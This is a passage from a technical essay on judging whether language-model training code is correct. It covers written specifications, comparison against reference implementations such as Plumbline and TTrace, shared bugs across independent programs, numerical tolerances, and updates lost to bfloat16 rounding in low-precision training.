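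The same could happen with k3. The average of r · ∇ log π(a) over tokens drawn from π equals the average of ∇ log π(a) over tokens drawn from ρ, so using k3 in the loss gives exactly the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. This is a reasonable penalty, and some developers choose it deliberately. A team that discovered the fault after an expensive run could say it had wanted KL(ρ‖π) all along, and nobody could refute that claim from the code.

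People can call something an error because it departs from an objective or a rule, even when they like the result or see little harm in it. Many observers welcomed the growing answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a sign that it was learning to think for longer, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributed part of the growth to a bias. OpenAI reported the exposure of its models' reasoning as an accident while arguing that it had done little harm.

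Developers' dislike of a result probably affects which errors they find. They search the code harder after a disappointing run than after a good one, so bugs that improve the results, or seem to, should survive longer. This is a reason to distrust counts of known bugs, but an undiscovered bug is still a departure from what the developers meant.

The more practical reply is that developers can write down their intentions before the run, which keeps them from revising those intentions in hindsight. *What Broke & Why* recommends recording the run's settings in a file called a manifest, including the KL estimator, whether the KL term is in the loss or the reward, and how the program averages the loss. It reports that the same GRPO recipe gives different results in three widely used libraries because they average the loss differently by default, so the name "GRPO" alone doesn't specify an algorithm.

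A manifest of settings covers only the lower levels, though. An entry such as "k3 in the loss" records the fault without revealing it. If the manifest also states that the objective is to maximize average reward minus a multiple of KL(π‖ρ), readers can use algebra to find the conflict between the two lines before training starts. The developers may then change either line.

It must also be clear whose written intentions count. Buda and Primiero argue that users of a computing system have requirements that may conflict with its specification. A library's maintainers may intend one average while the team that uses the library intends another. ISO 26262 suggests a reasonable solution, since it classifies each use of a tool separately. The team's documented use should then decide, and a library that does something else is in error for that use even if it matches its own manual. Redwood Research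 guesses that at Anthropic many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning away from the reward in all of them. A written rule helps in such an organisation only if it reaches everyone who can break it.

No list of intentions will be complete. Floridi and colleagues point out that anyone who tries to write every unwanted side effect into a camera's function will have to end the list with "and so on". Buda and colleagues therefore count an unforeseen use as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly disallows it. A safety assessor can use this rule to assign blame, but treating it as a rule about safety is dangerous, because a team could avoid having errors counted against it by writing down very little. The assessor can treat a missing rule as a defect in the specification and ask the developers to add it with a date. Suppose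 a laboratory decides only after training one model that its rewards must ignore written reasoning. Exposing the next model's reasoning to the rewards is then an error in training, while the same exposure in the first model remains a gap in the specification.

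## Comparing with a reference implementation

A specification can define what a training step should compute, but checking a program against it requires working out the answer separately. We can do this by hand for the one-weight network, where the two examples contribute gradients of −2 and −8 at w = 1, which average to −5. When a network has billions of weights, only another program can do the calculation.

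Weyuker, who described programs without a test oracle, used the term "pseudo-oracle" for a second program written independently to the same specification. Testers run both programs on the same inputs, and any difference between the outputs suggests a bug. Software engineers call this differential testing. The term includes "pseudo" because the second program may be wrong too.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. The paper calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A second program used as an oracle is incomplete if a bug of its own makes it reject correct results, and unsound if it shares a bug with the program under test and so accepts wrong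 ones.

### Three kinds of reference

References differ in how much code they share with the program under test. The easiest to set up is a simpler version of the same program, such as a run on one GPU used to check a run on eight. D³, a testing system that Wen and colleagues describe, trains automatically generated models with the work divided in different ways and checks that each run matches an undivided one. TrainVerify does something similar by proof, and nnTrace compares the numbers inside one distributed training step with those of a trusted run. These methods are good at finding mistakes in how the work is divided, but they can't find mistakes in code that both versions share. For example, the one-weight program without the average would give −10 both on a single GPU and on two GPUs with one example on each.

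The code that a developer releases with a model is a more independent reference. Training frameworks often rewrite a model to run fast on many GPUs. The released code tends to be slower and simpler, and somebody has usually checked that it works with the released weights.

The most independent reference is a second training stack that shares no code with the one being tested, not even the routines that multiply matrices. Comparing the two could in principle reveal a mistake at any level, but few organisations have two complete stacks.

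### What "correct" means in Plumbline

Plumbline, Amazon's system for validating training, is the most thorough attempt so far to find a reference for every part of a run. Wen and colleagues define correctness separately for nine parts:

| Part of the run | What "correct" means | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Software environment | The job runs the library versions that the framework declares | The framework's declarations |
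| Communication between GPUs | Every GPU receives the result that the operation defines | A formula |
| Training data | Training presents each conversation as the finished model will see it, and the loss covers the text that the model writes | The official chat template and tokenizer |
| Loading | The program builds and loads the released model | The official configuration and checkpoint |
| Saving and resuming | A resumed run continues from its saved state | The state at the moment of saving |
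| Export | The exported file contains the trained model and runs as the original does | The original checkpoint |
| Loss and weight update | The loss is the average over the tokens the model should learn, and the update follows the recipe's settings | A recalculation with more digits |
| Gradients | The gradients and loss of one step match, apart from noise | The model's own released code |
| Whole run | The run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end | The published recipe |

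(A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. A chat template turns a conversation into one long text, with markers that show who is speaking.)

None of these references comes from the code under test, and only the gradients need a second implementation of the model. Most of the other parts have a single correct output, so Plumbline requires an exact match. This gives more reason to doubt premise 3, that the output of a training pipeline is a set of weights, because most of the other things a pipeline produces can be checked against a reference.

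The export check creates a case where the correct weights are known in advance. Plumbline trains the model for one step with a learning rate of 0. Since w − 0 · g = w whatever the gradient is, the exported weights must match the originals bit for bit, and any difference comes from the conversion between file formats. To check loading, Plumbline first fills every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loader skips will still be NaN afterward.

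To check the gradients, Plumbline trains the first layers of the released model, enough to include every type of layer, for one step in the framework. It also runs the same texts through the released code on a CPU, in 32-bit arithmetic and one text at a time, so that the two calculations share no GPU routines and no method of dividing the work. It compares the gradients for each group of layers, with a tolerance set from measured noise. It repeats the comparison with one setting changed at a time, because a layer that works under the recommended settings can fail under others that the framework supports.

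If a tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline adds that fault to a copy of the data and counts the check as passed only if the check detects it.

### What Plumbline found

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to five language models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They counted each cause once per framework, so the number of distinct mistakes may be a little lower. Checks that compare a part of training with its reference were first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Checks on whole runs, which look for instability and departures from the recipe, were first to find only one, and at least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed these checks.

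One silent problem affected the gradients of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The framework had split the model's layers among eight GPUs, and each GPU computed part of the gradient for the weights that rescale attention queries. Adding the eight parts gives every GPU a copy of the full gradient g. The software then added the eight copies together, so these weights received 8g, but the loss still fell. Adam would hide much of this mistake, as it would hide the missing average in the one-weight network, so a check of the updated weights alone could have missed it.

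Another concerned the loss mask, which marks the tokens that count towards the loss. In fine-tuning on conversations, the mask normally includes the model's replies and leaves out the user's messages. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it also left out the token that ends a reply, so the fine-tuning did not teach the model to stop. The loss still fell as usual because it included the rest of each reply.

Comparing with a single-GPU run of the same framework would have revealed the eightfold gradient, because the extra addition has an effect only when several GPUs share a layer. It would have missed the incomplete mask, because both runs would have used the same one. Plumbline found that mistake by comparing every token and label with a version built from the model's official template.

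Even a large mistake can pass the whole-run checks. While loading gpt-oss-20b, one framework swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts (parallel sub-networks, of which the model uses a few at a time). The matrices were square, so their shapes still fitted. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks, which don't test the value of the loss. The AI agent that operates Plumbline noticed the swap while reading the conversion code, and the gradient comparison confirmed it.

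These counts cover only what one system found, so they can't be used to estimate how many problems remain. They do show how hard it is to decide what counts as part of the tool. In 27 of the 61 cases, the cause was in a library that the framework depends on, so an assessor who examined only the framework's own code would have missed it.

### A second stack that shares no code

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, compared two complete stacks: PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training neural networks, and numbat, a framework they wrote from scratch in the programming language Zig. On both, they fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 596 million weights, on 168,574 medical questions and answers. They kept the original weights fixed and trained about 10 million additional ones.

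Both stacks read the same configuration file, which fixed everything that determines the arithmetic of an update. If a framework's default disagreed with the file, the file took precedence. The comparison had four levels:

- the results of single operations, and the loss of the model before any fine-tuning
- the weights after each stack had loaded the released model
- the exact tokens that each stack produced from the same record
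- the loss on held-out examples during training.

The levels are in this order because a mistake at one level can explain disagreements at the levels after it.

Before fine-tuning, the PyTorch and numbat stacks both gave a loss of 3.672389. Each stack then fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data, evaluating it at 42 matching points on the same 512 held-out examples. The losses differed by 0.134% on average and by 0.316% at most, and neither stack's loss was consistently higher. The median gradient size was 3.238 in PyTorch and 3.240 in numbat.

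This agreement is harder to interpret. Tran and Dang used one seed throughout and did not measure how much two runs of the same stack differ when the seed changes, so calling 0.134% small is a judgement, as they acknowledge. The difference in loss is about 0.003. That looks small beside the standard deviation between seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which was about 0.008 for a model half this size, but those runs began from random weights and probably varied more than fine-tuning runs do. Tran and Dang also fixed faults as the comparison exposed them, which partly explains the agreement.

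The loss may not be very sensitive to errors, either. The numbat run stopped at update 8,912 of 10,536 and resumed without the optimizer's running averages, because nobody had saved them. This is clearly an error by Plumbline's standard, but no evaluation before or after the interruption differed by more than 0.316%.

### The faults that the second stack exposed

The study is more convincing about faults than about agreement. Tran and Dang found 17 faults, five of which caused obvious breakdowns such as running out of memory. The most harmful fault was in the chat template. Qwen3's format puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the final reply, but the training text followed a generic layout. The run's loss was 5.8% higher than the PyTorch run's, though every training metric looked normal. Fixing the template changed the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the 0.0003 change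 from fixing two arithmetic faults.

The factor of 500 is one observation on one small model, and an arithmetic fault can do more damage than these two did. But Plumbline's results support the same conclusion. Wrong tokens and loss masks made up 11 of its 32 silent problems, more than any other pattern. The code that lays out the training text is often specific to one project, so tests of the framework don't cover it.

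Some details of the fault list are doubtful. Tran and Dang reconstructed from their development notes which comparison had exposed each fault, and their table marks no comparison for seven of the 17. They list the training loss as having exposed the two arithmetic faults, although the effect of those faults was about a tenth of the ordinary difference between the stacks. They say the best remedy would be to put each fault back and run every comparison against it.

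They also controlled numbat from six programming languages. All six versions call the same numbat routines, so they count as one test of the arithmetic, but the languages manage memory and simultaneous tasks differently, which exposed four more of the 17 faults. Go, for example, can move a running task from one thread to another. Numbat had a separate setting for each thread that controlled whether it recorded the calculation for the backward pass. A forward pass could therefore begin on a thread with recording on and continue on one with recording off. Neither Python nor Zig moves tasks this way, so the fault could not appear in those versions. The differences between implementations therefore matter more than the number that agree.

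The quickest of these comparisons take minutes. One can compare the untrained model's loss in both programs, then compare the tokens for a few records, which would have caught the template fault before training began.

### When the reference is missing or wrong

A new kind of network may have no second implementation. When Wen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hugging Face's library did not yet include it, so Plumbline gave no verdict on the model's layers. They consider two substitutes, each with a limitation. The developer's code for running the finished model covers only the forward pass, and runs of the framework under different settings share the code being tested. Plumbline reports a comparison it can't complete as inconclusive or not evaluated, never as a pass, which seems the right rule for a safety assessor too.

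This gap matters because many mistakes occur in new parts. Of Plumbline's 61 problems, 28 were in parts specific to one model. If a carmaker designs its own network for recognising pedestrians, no outside developer will have released code to compare it with. The carmaker can pay a separate team to write a slow, simple version, which needs to handle only a few layers and a few images.

A reference can also contain a bug. People often treat Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compared its versions of several language models with those in vLLM, a program that runs trained models quickly. Their tool, Emerge, joins the two calculations in one graph and checks piece by piece, by proof or testing, whether they are equivalent. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems, which the developers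 confirmed.

One of the new problems involved a GPT-2 configuration setting that controls whether attention scores are scaled. The usual scaling divides each score by the square root of the vector length, so for vectors of 64 numbers the setting changes the scores by a factor of 8. The faster attention routines in both Transformers and vLLM ignored the setting. A tester comparing one fast routine with the other might have found perfect agreement and concluded that both were right.

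References that a language model writes need checking as well. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had language models read old bug reports and write tests for similar functions. One bug report concerned multiplication, where a · b should equal b · a. The language model applied this rule to a function that computes remainders. The rule doesn't hold there, because 7 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. A later validation stage discarded the test.

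Official code sometimes differs from the published algorithm. Google released BERT, a 2018 language model, with a version of the Adam optimizer that leaves out the correction to the running averages, which divides them by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t. With a steady gradient and the usual settings, its first update is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times, the correct size. The tenth is about 6.5 times the correct size and the thousandth about 1.3 times. A programmer who correctly implemented Adam from the paper and tested it against BERT's code would have found a large discrepancy even though the new program had no mistake.

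### Two programs with the same bug

Some engineers once argued that testers could avoid the laborious job of working out correct answers. They would instead run two programs on huge numbers of inputs and assume that the output was correct whenever the programs agreed. This assumption is safe only if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared each output with that of a 28th program, which had already passed several million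 tests.

The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Some pairs failed together especially often. Version 20 failed on all 323 cases where version 8 failed. If version 20 had served as the reference for version 8, it could have exposed these failures only where the two gave different wrong answers.

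About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosine hardly changes near zero. Angles of 0 and 0.01 radians have cosines of 1 and 0.99995, which a comparison of limited precision may treat as equal.

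Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so that people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. Their result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some advocates of multi-version programming of misrepresenting their work.

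AI coding agents have made second implementations easy to produce, so it is again urgent to know whether separate implementations fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the initial tests, they counted 429 shared failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Models trained on much the same text may also share misconceptions.

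Redundancy still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. So comparison with a second program is good evidence, but multiplying the two failure rates overestimates how good it is.

For neural networks, some evidence on shared bugs comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch and report that comparing its CPU and GPU versions would have missed 30. Of the 31 bugs, 21 were misleading messages or functions that misbehaved in some other way, and only one was a wrong gradient. A comparison of numbers could hardly detect a badly worded message, so the result doesn't mean that the comparison misses 97% of wrong numbers. Still, it would have missed the one wrong gradient. The CPU and GPU versions belong to the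 same library and follow the same design, so comparing them is more like checking code against a simpler version of itself than against an independent stack.

### Which of the two programs is wrong

If two programs disagree by more than rounding can explain, and the specification allows only one answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Some disagreements aren't bugs, since two programs may legitimately draw different random numbers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) therefore treats a difference between CPU and GPU results only as a potential bug, and describes a manual check of every report.

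Some safety systems only need to detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the aircraft could fly and land safely without it. If two implementations disagree, a training pipeline can likewise stop the run or hold back the model until someone explains the difference. This is safe but expensive, and an assessor could accept it as an error-detection measure without asking which program to trust.

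To repair the pipeline, engineers need to know which program is wrong. They usually begin by narrowing down where the disagreement arises. Wen and colleagues work down from the whole run to one GPU, one layer and one operation, and they traced 50 of their 61 cases to a particular piece of code. For a single operation, someone can calculate the right answer from a formula or recalculate it with more digits. If one program gives −10 for the one-weight network and another gives −5, the formula for the gradient shows which is right without a third program. Wen and colleagues then make a single change and run the failed job again. If the problem disappears, they have good evidence of its cause. A person reviews each finding before it goes to the teams that train models.

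Taking a vote among three or more programs is quicker, but two programs with the same bug will outvote a correct one. Voting is least reliable on inputs that programmers find hard, because they are more likely to make the same mistakes there.

ZVEI's guideline accepts comparison with a second code generator as a reason for high confidence in error detection. By analogy, comparing a training pipeline with a reference implementation could justify high confidence that errors in the pipeline would be detected. Anyone making this argument would have to state what the two programs share, including libraries, authors and the specification, and which parts of the pipeline the comparison leaves out.

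### Correct by convention

Sometimes neither a formula nor the model's purpose determines which implementation is right. For example, no mathematical rule requires a reply to start with an empty reasoning block. If Qwen's developers had trained Qwen3 without one, the generic layout might have been right and the empty block a mistake. Anyone who fine-tunes Qwen3 has to follow its template because the released weights were trained with it.

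A bug can also become the behaviour that later users need to reproduce. Suppose a developer trains a model with the wrong constant in its attention formula. The weights adjust to that constant during training, so a framework that uses the textbook value will make the released model worse, and anyone who fine-tunes the model needs to keep the developer's constant. Likewise, a team that wants to reproduce BERT exactly must leave out Adam's bias correction, even though omitting it would be an error under a specification that calls for Adam. Competition organisers also set references. Wen and colleagues note that one division of MLPerf, a benchmark of training speed, requires entries to be mathematically equivalent to a reference implementation.

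In one of Plumbline's cases, the optimizer updated weights in a 16-bit format with a learning rate of 0.000005, and rounding left 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed at their old values. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in bfloat16 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of 0.02 gives 0.02 again. Plumbline counts these updates as lost because it compares them with a recalculation that keeps more digits. The framework's developers could reply that the program followed the rules of 16-bit arithmetic and that the user chose the format. Whether the program or the user's choice is at fault depends on whether the specification names the format or only the update.

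A convention can be a reasonable basis for calling something an error. The IEC definition includes specified values, which can be just as arbitrary, such as an interface's requirement that messages be eight bytes long. But a convention works only if people have adopted it before the comparison and said exactly which version of which program is the reference for each part of the run. "Whatever Transformers does" is not precise enough. When the Transformers developers corrected the GPT-2 setting, a program that had copied the old behaviour became wrong by this standard, even though its code had not changed. Keeping to one version prevents this, but it means treating that version's known bugs as correct. As a compromise, Plumbline uses a version of the reference with its known fixes, freezes the rules for each Plumbline release, and judges the stored records again when a new release comes out.

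## How large a numerical difference must be to count as an error

If one program gives −10 for the gradient of the one-weight network and another gives −5, the difference is too large to come from rounding. If they give −5.01 and −5, it is harder to tell whether rounding is the cause. Two correct programs rarely agree to the last bit, since they may add numbers in different orders. Comparing them therefore requires a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement.

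If rounding causes only small differences and bugs cause only large ones, engineers can measure the gap between them, and any tolerance in that gap will separate rounding from bugs. If the two ranges overlap, there is no such gap, and whoever chooses the tolerance also decides which differences to call errors.

### Estimating the noise

In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of nnTrace, the system that compares one training step on many GPUs with a trusted run. TTrace records the tensors (arrays of numbers) that enter and leave each part of the network, forwards and backwards, and computes a relative error for each one:

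relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

Here A is the tensor from a trusted single-GPU program, B is the same tensor from the program under test, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. If A is (3, 4) and B is (3, 4.05), the relative error is 0.05/5, or 1%.

Machine precision, written ε, is the largest relative error that rounding a single number can cause. For bfloat16 it is about 0.4%, though some people define it as twice that. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why ε is a poor threshold for deciding that a difference is an error. Rounding errors build up as numbers pass through the layers, so even a correct program's results can differ by more than ε in the deeper ones. Training also mixes formats with different precision, so no single ε fits the whole network.

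They therefore work out how fast the error should grow. In a simplified version of their argument, e_l is the relative error after layer l. The layer passes on the error in its input, multiplied by at most some factor C, and its own rounding adds at most c · ε, where c is a modest constant:

e_l ≤ C · e_(l−1) + c · ε

If C is 1, every layer adds the same amount, so the error after L layers is at most L · c · ε. The expected error is roughly proportional to the number of layers times machine precision.

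This result holds only if the layers are smooth, meaning that C is close to 1. With 128 layers, the bound is 128 · c · ε if C is exactly 1, but about 2 million · c · ε if C is 1.1. Jiang and colleagues prove that a newly initialised transformer layer, the building block of most language models, is very probably smooth. Its C exceeds 1 by at most a term of order 1/√d, where d is the number of values that represent each token. If d is 4,096 and C is 1 + 1/64, the bound for 128 layers is about 400 · c · ε, so even with smooth layers it is only roughly proportional to the number of layers. The proof does not cover layers that training has changed. For gradients, the bound grows with the number of layers the gradient has passed back through, and the proof also assumes a numerically stable backward pass.

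Nobody knows C and c for a real network, so TTrace measures their combined effect. It runs the trusted program on a batch, changes the input at random by about ε, and runs the program again. The difference between the two runs shows how much the network amplifies a disturbance the size of a rounding error. If the program under test differs from the trusted one by far more than this, rounding is unlikely to be the cause. To locate the cause, TTrace gives each part of the network the same input in both programs, so that an error in one part cannot spread to the next.

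### A wide gap and a narrow one

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that Jiang and colleagues reproduced from the issue pages of Megatron-LM (NVIDIA's framework for training on many GPUs) and a companion library. It also found three new bugs, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. TTrace took 54 seconds to find one of the known bugs, in which splitting the table of token embeddings among GPUs caused the program to look up the wrong entries.

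For two of the bugs, Jiang and colleagues plotted the error layer by layer. It reached about 100 times machine precision, which in bfloat16 is a relative error of around 40%. A correct program that split the work in the same way stayed near machine precision. Many bugs cause errors this large because they leave out or repeat a whole operation. The missing average in the one-weight network gives a relative error of 100%, and the eightfold gradient that Plumbline found gives 700%.

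With a gap this wide, the exact tolerance hardly matters. But the sample favours large errors, since people had already noticed the known bugs and TTrace had to be able to detect the new ones. The gap also depends on where one measures. The error from the embedding bug was largest in the first layers, and the correct layers after them greatly reduced it.

Plumbline uses a more explicit rule. For each group of layers, it computes the relative error s between the framework's gradient and the reference's 32-bit gradient. It also measures two noise floors:

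- F₁ is the relative error between two runs of the unchanged recipe.
- F₂ is the relative error between the reference's own 16-bit and 32-bit runs.

The group fails if s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂). Taking the larger floor is sensible because F₁ is zero for a perfectly repeatable framework, so using F₁ alone would count any rounding difference as a failure.

Wen and colleagues checked the factor of 4 on three models in three frameworks. In runs without a known defect, s was at most 3.44 times the larger floor. In steps that had a known defect and failed, it was at least 4.35 times that floor. A factor of 3 would therefore have rejected at least one run without a known defect, and a factor of 5 would have passed at least one defective step.

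The gap may not be real. A step fails only if s is more than 4 times the floor, so the lowest figure among failing steps had to be above 4, no matter how many defective steps scored lower. The 3.44 has a similar weakness, because the runs without a known defect may include some with small undiscovered bugs. The calibration is useful for showing that the bound did not reject these runs, but it cannot show how many faults the bound misses.

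Suppose the larger noise floor is 1%, so the bound is 4%, and a program divides the summed loss by 100 tokens when it should divide by 103. Every gradient is then 3% too large, s is 0.03, and the group passes. (Plumbline would probably catch this fault when it separately recalculates the loss, because that check has a tighter tolerance.) The program is still wrong, because the formula requires 103. The tolerance affects only which errors the comparison can detect, so a pass means that any error in that part of the gradient is smaller than the bound.

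In the cases so far, the tolerance has not determined whether something is an error. This claim is harder to defend when the code implements the right formula and the whole difference comes from rounding.

### Updates too small to store

In the Plumbline case where 92% of the sampled weights failed to move, the arithmetic was correct by the rules of bfloat16. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight moves only if the update is larger than half that gap, or 0.00006. A thousand updates of 0.000005 should move the weight by 0.005, a quarter of its value, but they leave it unchanged.

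*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) gives the general rule that an update to a weight w disappears if it is smaller than |w|/512, and for some weights, updates up to |w|/256 disappear too. An update of 0.00001 therefore cannot change any weight with a magnitude above about 0.004. In the robot-control model SmolVLA, 88% of the weights in the part that produces actions are above that size.

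The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits. Small updates add up in that copy, and in the example the 16-bit copy moves after about 13 steps. Stochastic rounding avoids the second copy by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close the exact result is to each neighbour. An update of 0.000005 then moves the weight by 0.00012 about 4% of the time, so the average change is 0.000005. *ELMO* (2025) describes a third remedy, Kahan summation, which stores what each rounding discarded and adds it to the next update.

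Stochastic rounding does not make any single operation more accurate, as *ELMO* also points out, and it often makes one less accurate. Rounding the tiny update away leaves the weight wrong by 0.000005, while rounding it up leaves an error of about 0.000117. A tester who judged each addition by its distance from the exact answer would prefer to round the update away, even though this stops the weight from being updated. Yet in a pretraining experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), stochastic rounding brought 16-bit weights close to the performance of 32-bit ones.

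Lost updates also change which learning rate works best. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied how many of a model's blocks of layers were trained. With ordinary 16-bit updates, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so the best rate for 16 blocks was about a quarter of the rate for one. With stochastic rounding, it was inversely proportional to the number itself, so the best rate for 16 blocks was about a sixteenth of the rate for one. A team that tunes its learning rate on a program that loses updates is therefore partly compensating for the loss, perhaps without knowing it.

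Even with a 32-bit copy, rounding has visible effects in reinforcement learning, where a 16-bit copy of the model generates the text. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that of the weights that changed in the 32-bit copy of an 8-billion-weight model in one step, only 1.27% changed in the 16-bit copy. Papers disagree about whether this is a problem:

- *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) treats it as a hidden mismatch between the model that the optimizer improves and the model that generates the text, and offers a fix.
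- *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) calls it weight sticking. It found that bfloat16 needed more training steps than FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing, and that stochastic rounding closed the gap.
- *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) takes advantage of it. If more than 99% of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one step to the next, a program can save communication by sending only the few that changed.

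The last of these adds that updates are delayed when there is a 32-bit copy of the weights, but lost for good when only 16-bit weights exist. This is probably the most useful distinction for an assessor. A delayed update still reaches the finished model if training continues long enough, so the delay mainly affects the speed of training.

### Correct rounding that adds up

For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small language model, reported that the loss could explode after several thousand steps with bfloat16 and flash attention, a fast way of computing attention. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced one such case to rounding. They replayed the same batches in the same order, moving one calculation at a time to 32 bits, and found that changing a single product inside attention was enough to keep training stable.

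For each token, attention computes a weighted average of numbers that belong to the other tokens. To keep the numbers from getting too large, the program computes each unnormalised weight as exp(score − highest score), so the token with the highest score gets a weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both get a weight of exactly 1. In the part of the network that failed, the numbers being averaged were mostly negative, so the program was adding pairs of negative 16-bit numbers.

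Such a sum can need one more binary digit than the format has, which puts it exactly halfway between two numbers the format can store. Tiny contributions from other tokens then push it past halfway. In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399. The nearest bfloat16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, and their midpoint is −4.703125. The sum lies just beyond the midpoint, so the program correctly rounds it to −4.71875, which is 0.015 too low. The next such sum tends to be too low as well.

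In the backward pass, the program multiplied these errors by gradients that were also mostly negative, so the resulting errors were mostly positive and pushed the same weights in much the same direction step after step until the loss exploded. Qiu and Yao's fix subtracts a different constant when scores tie, so that no unnormalised weight is exactly 1. The constant cancels when the program normalises the average, so the old and new programs would give identical results in exact arithmetic. With the new program, training ran for 600,000 steps without an explosion. Qiu and Yao reproduced their findings on three kinds of chip, but they studied only one failure in GPT-2, and other architectures and formats may fail differently.

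A tolerance for a single step is badly suited to errors that accumulate over many steps, because their direction matters more than their size. Over 10,000 steps, random errors of size e partly cancel and typically sum to about 100e, while errors of the same size that all point the same way sum to 10,000e. A measured noise floor can also hide this bias, because if the reference's 16-bit run rounds in the same biased way, the bias becomes part of F₂ and raises the tolerance. A better test would average the signed differences over many batches, which shrinks random errors but not a bias.

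Lost precision also interrupted the training of a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a language model with 550 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. To speed up communication, the engineers had switched a gradient sum for the output layer from 32 bits to bfloat16. Two extra parts of the model, which learned to predict tokens further ahead, also contributed to this sum, but their contributions were each multiplied by only 0.05 and were essentially lost in bfloat16. At about 8 trillion tokens the loss diverged. Training became stable again after the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sum.

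### How developers accept less precise training

Developers reduce precision on purpose because it makes training faster, and they need a way to decide whether the result is good enough. They usually train one model in the lower-precision format and another in a more precise one, then calculate the percentage difference between their losses.

The standard in 2022 was strict, requiring the results of 8-bit training to be indistinguishable from those of 16-bit training. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) tested 8-bit training on many models and reported that, with one exception among its image models, the results were within the run-to-run variation of 16-bit training.

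The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares training in 8-bit arithmetic with training in bfloat16 on two models smaller than DeepSeek-V3, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss with 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.25% of the loss with bfloat16, a difference DeepSeek described as well within the acceptable range of training randomness.

Later measurements cast some doubt on that description. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models three times each with the same recipe and found that the final losses differed by 0.03% to 0.06%. The 0.25% difference is about four times the top of that range, which suggests that it was already a small but real degradation. This does not refute DeepSeek's description, because the models and recipes were different and three runs may understate the variation.

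With 4-bit formats the cost is unmistakable. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 numbers a shared scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) tested it on 10 trillion tokens, and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the loss gap by treating unusually large values separately. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) compared several 4-bit recipes for one model. The reported gaps are:

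| Source | Weights in the model | Format and baseline | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | two smaller test models | 8-bit against 16-bit | under 0.25% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 4-bit against 8-bit | under 1%, rising to slightly above 1.5% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 4-bit against 16-bit | 0.588% |
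| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 4-bit against 16-bit | under 0.4% on average |
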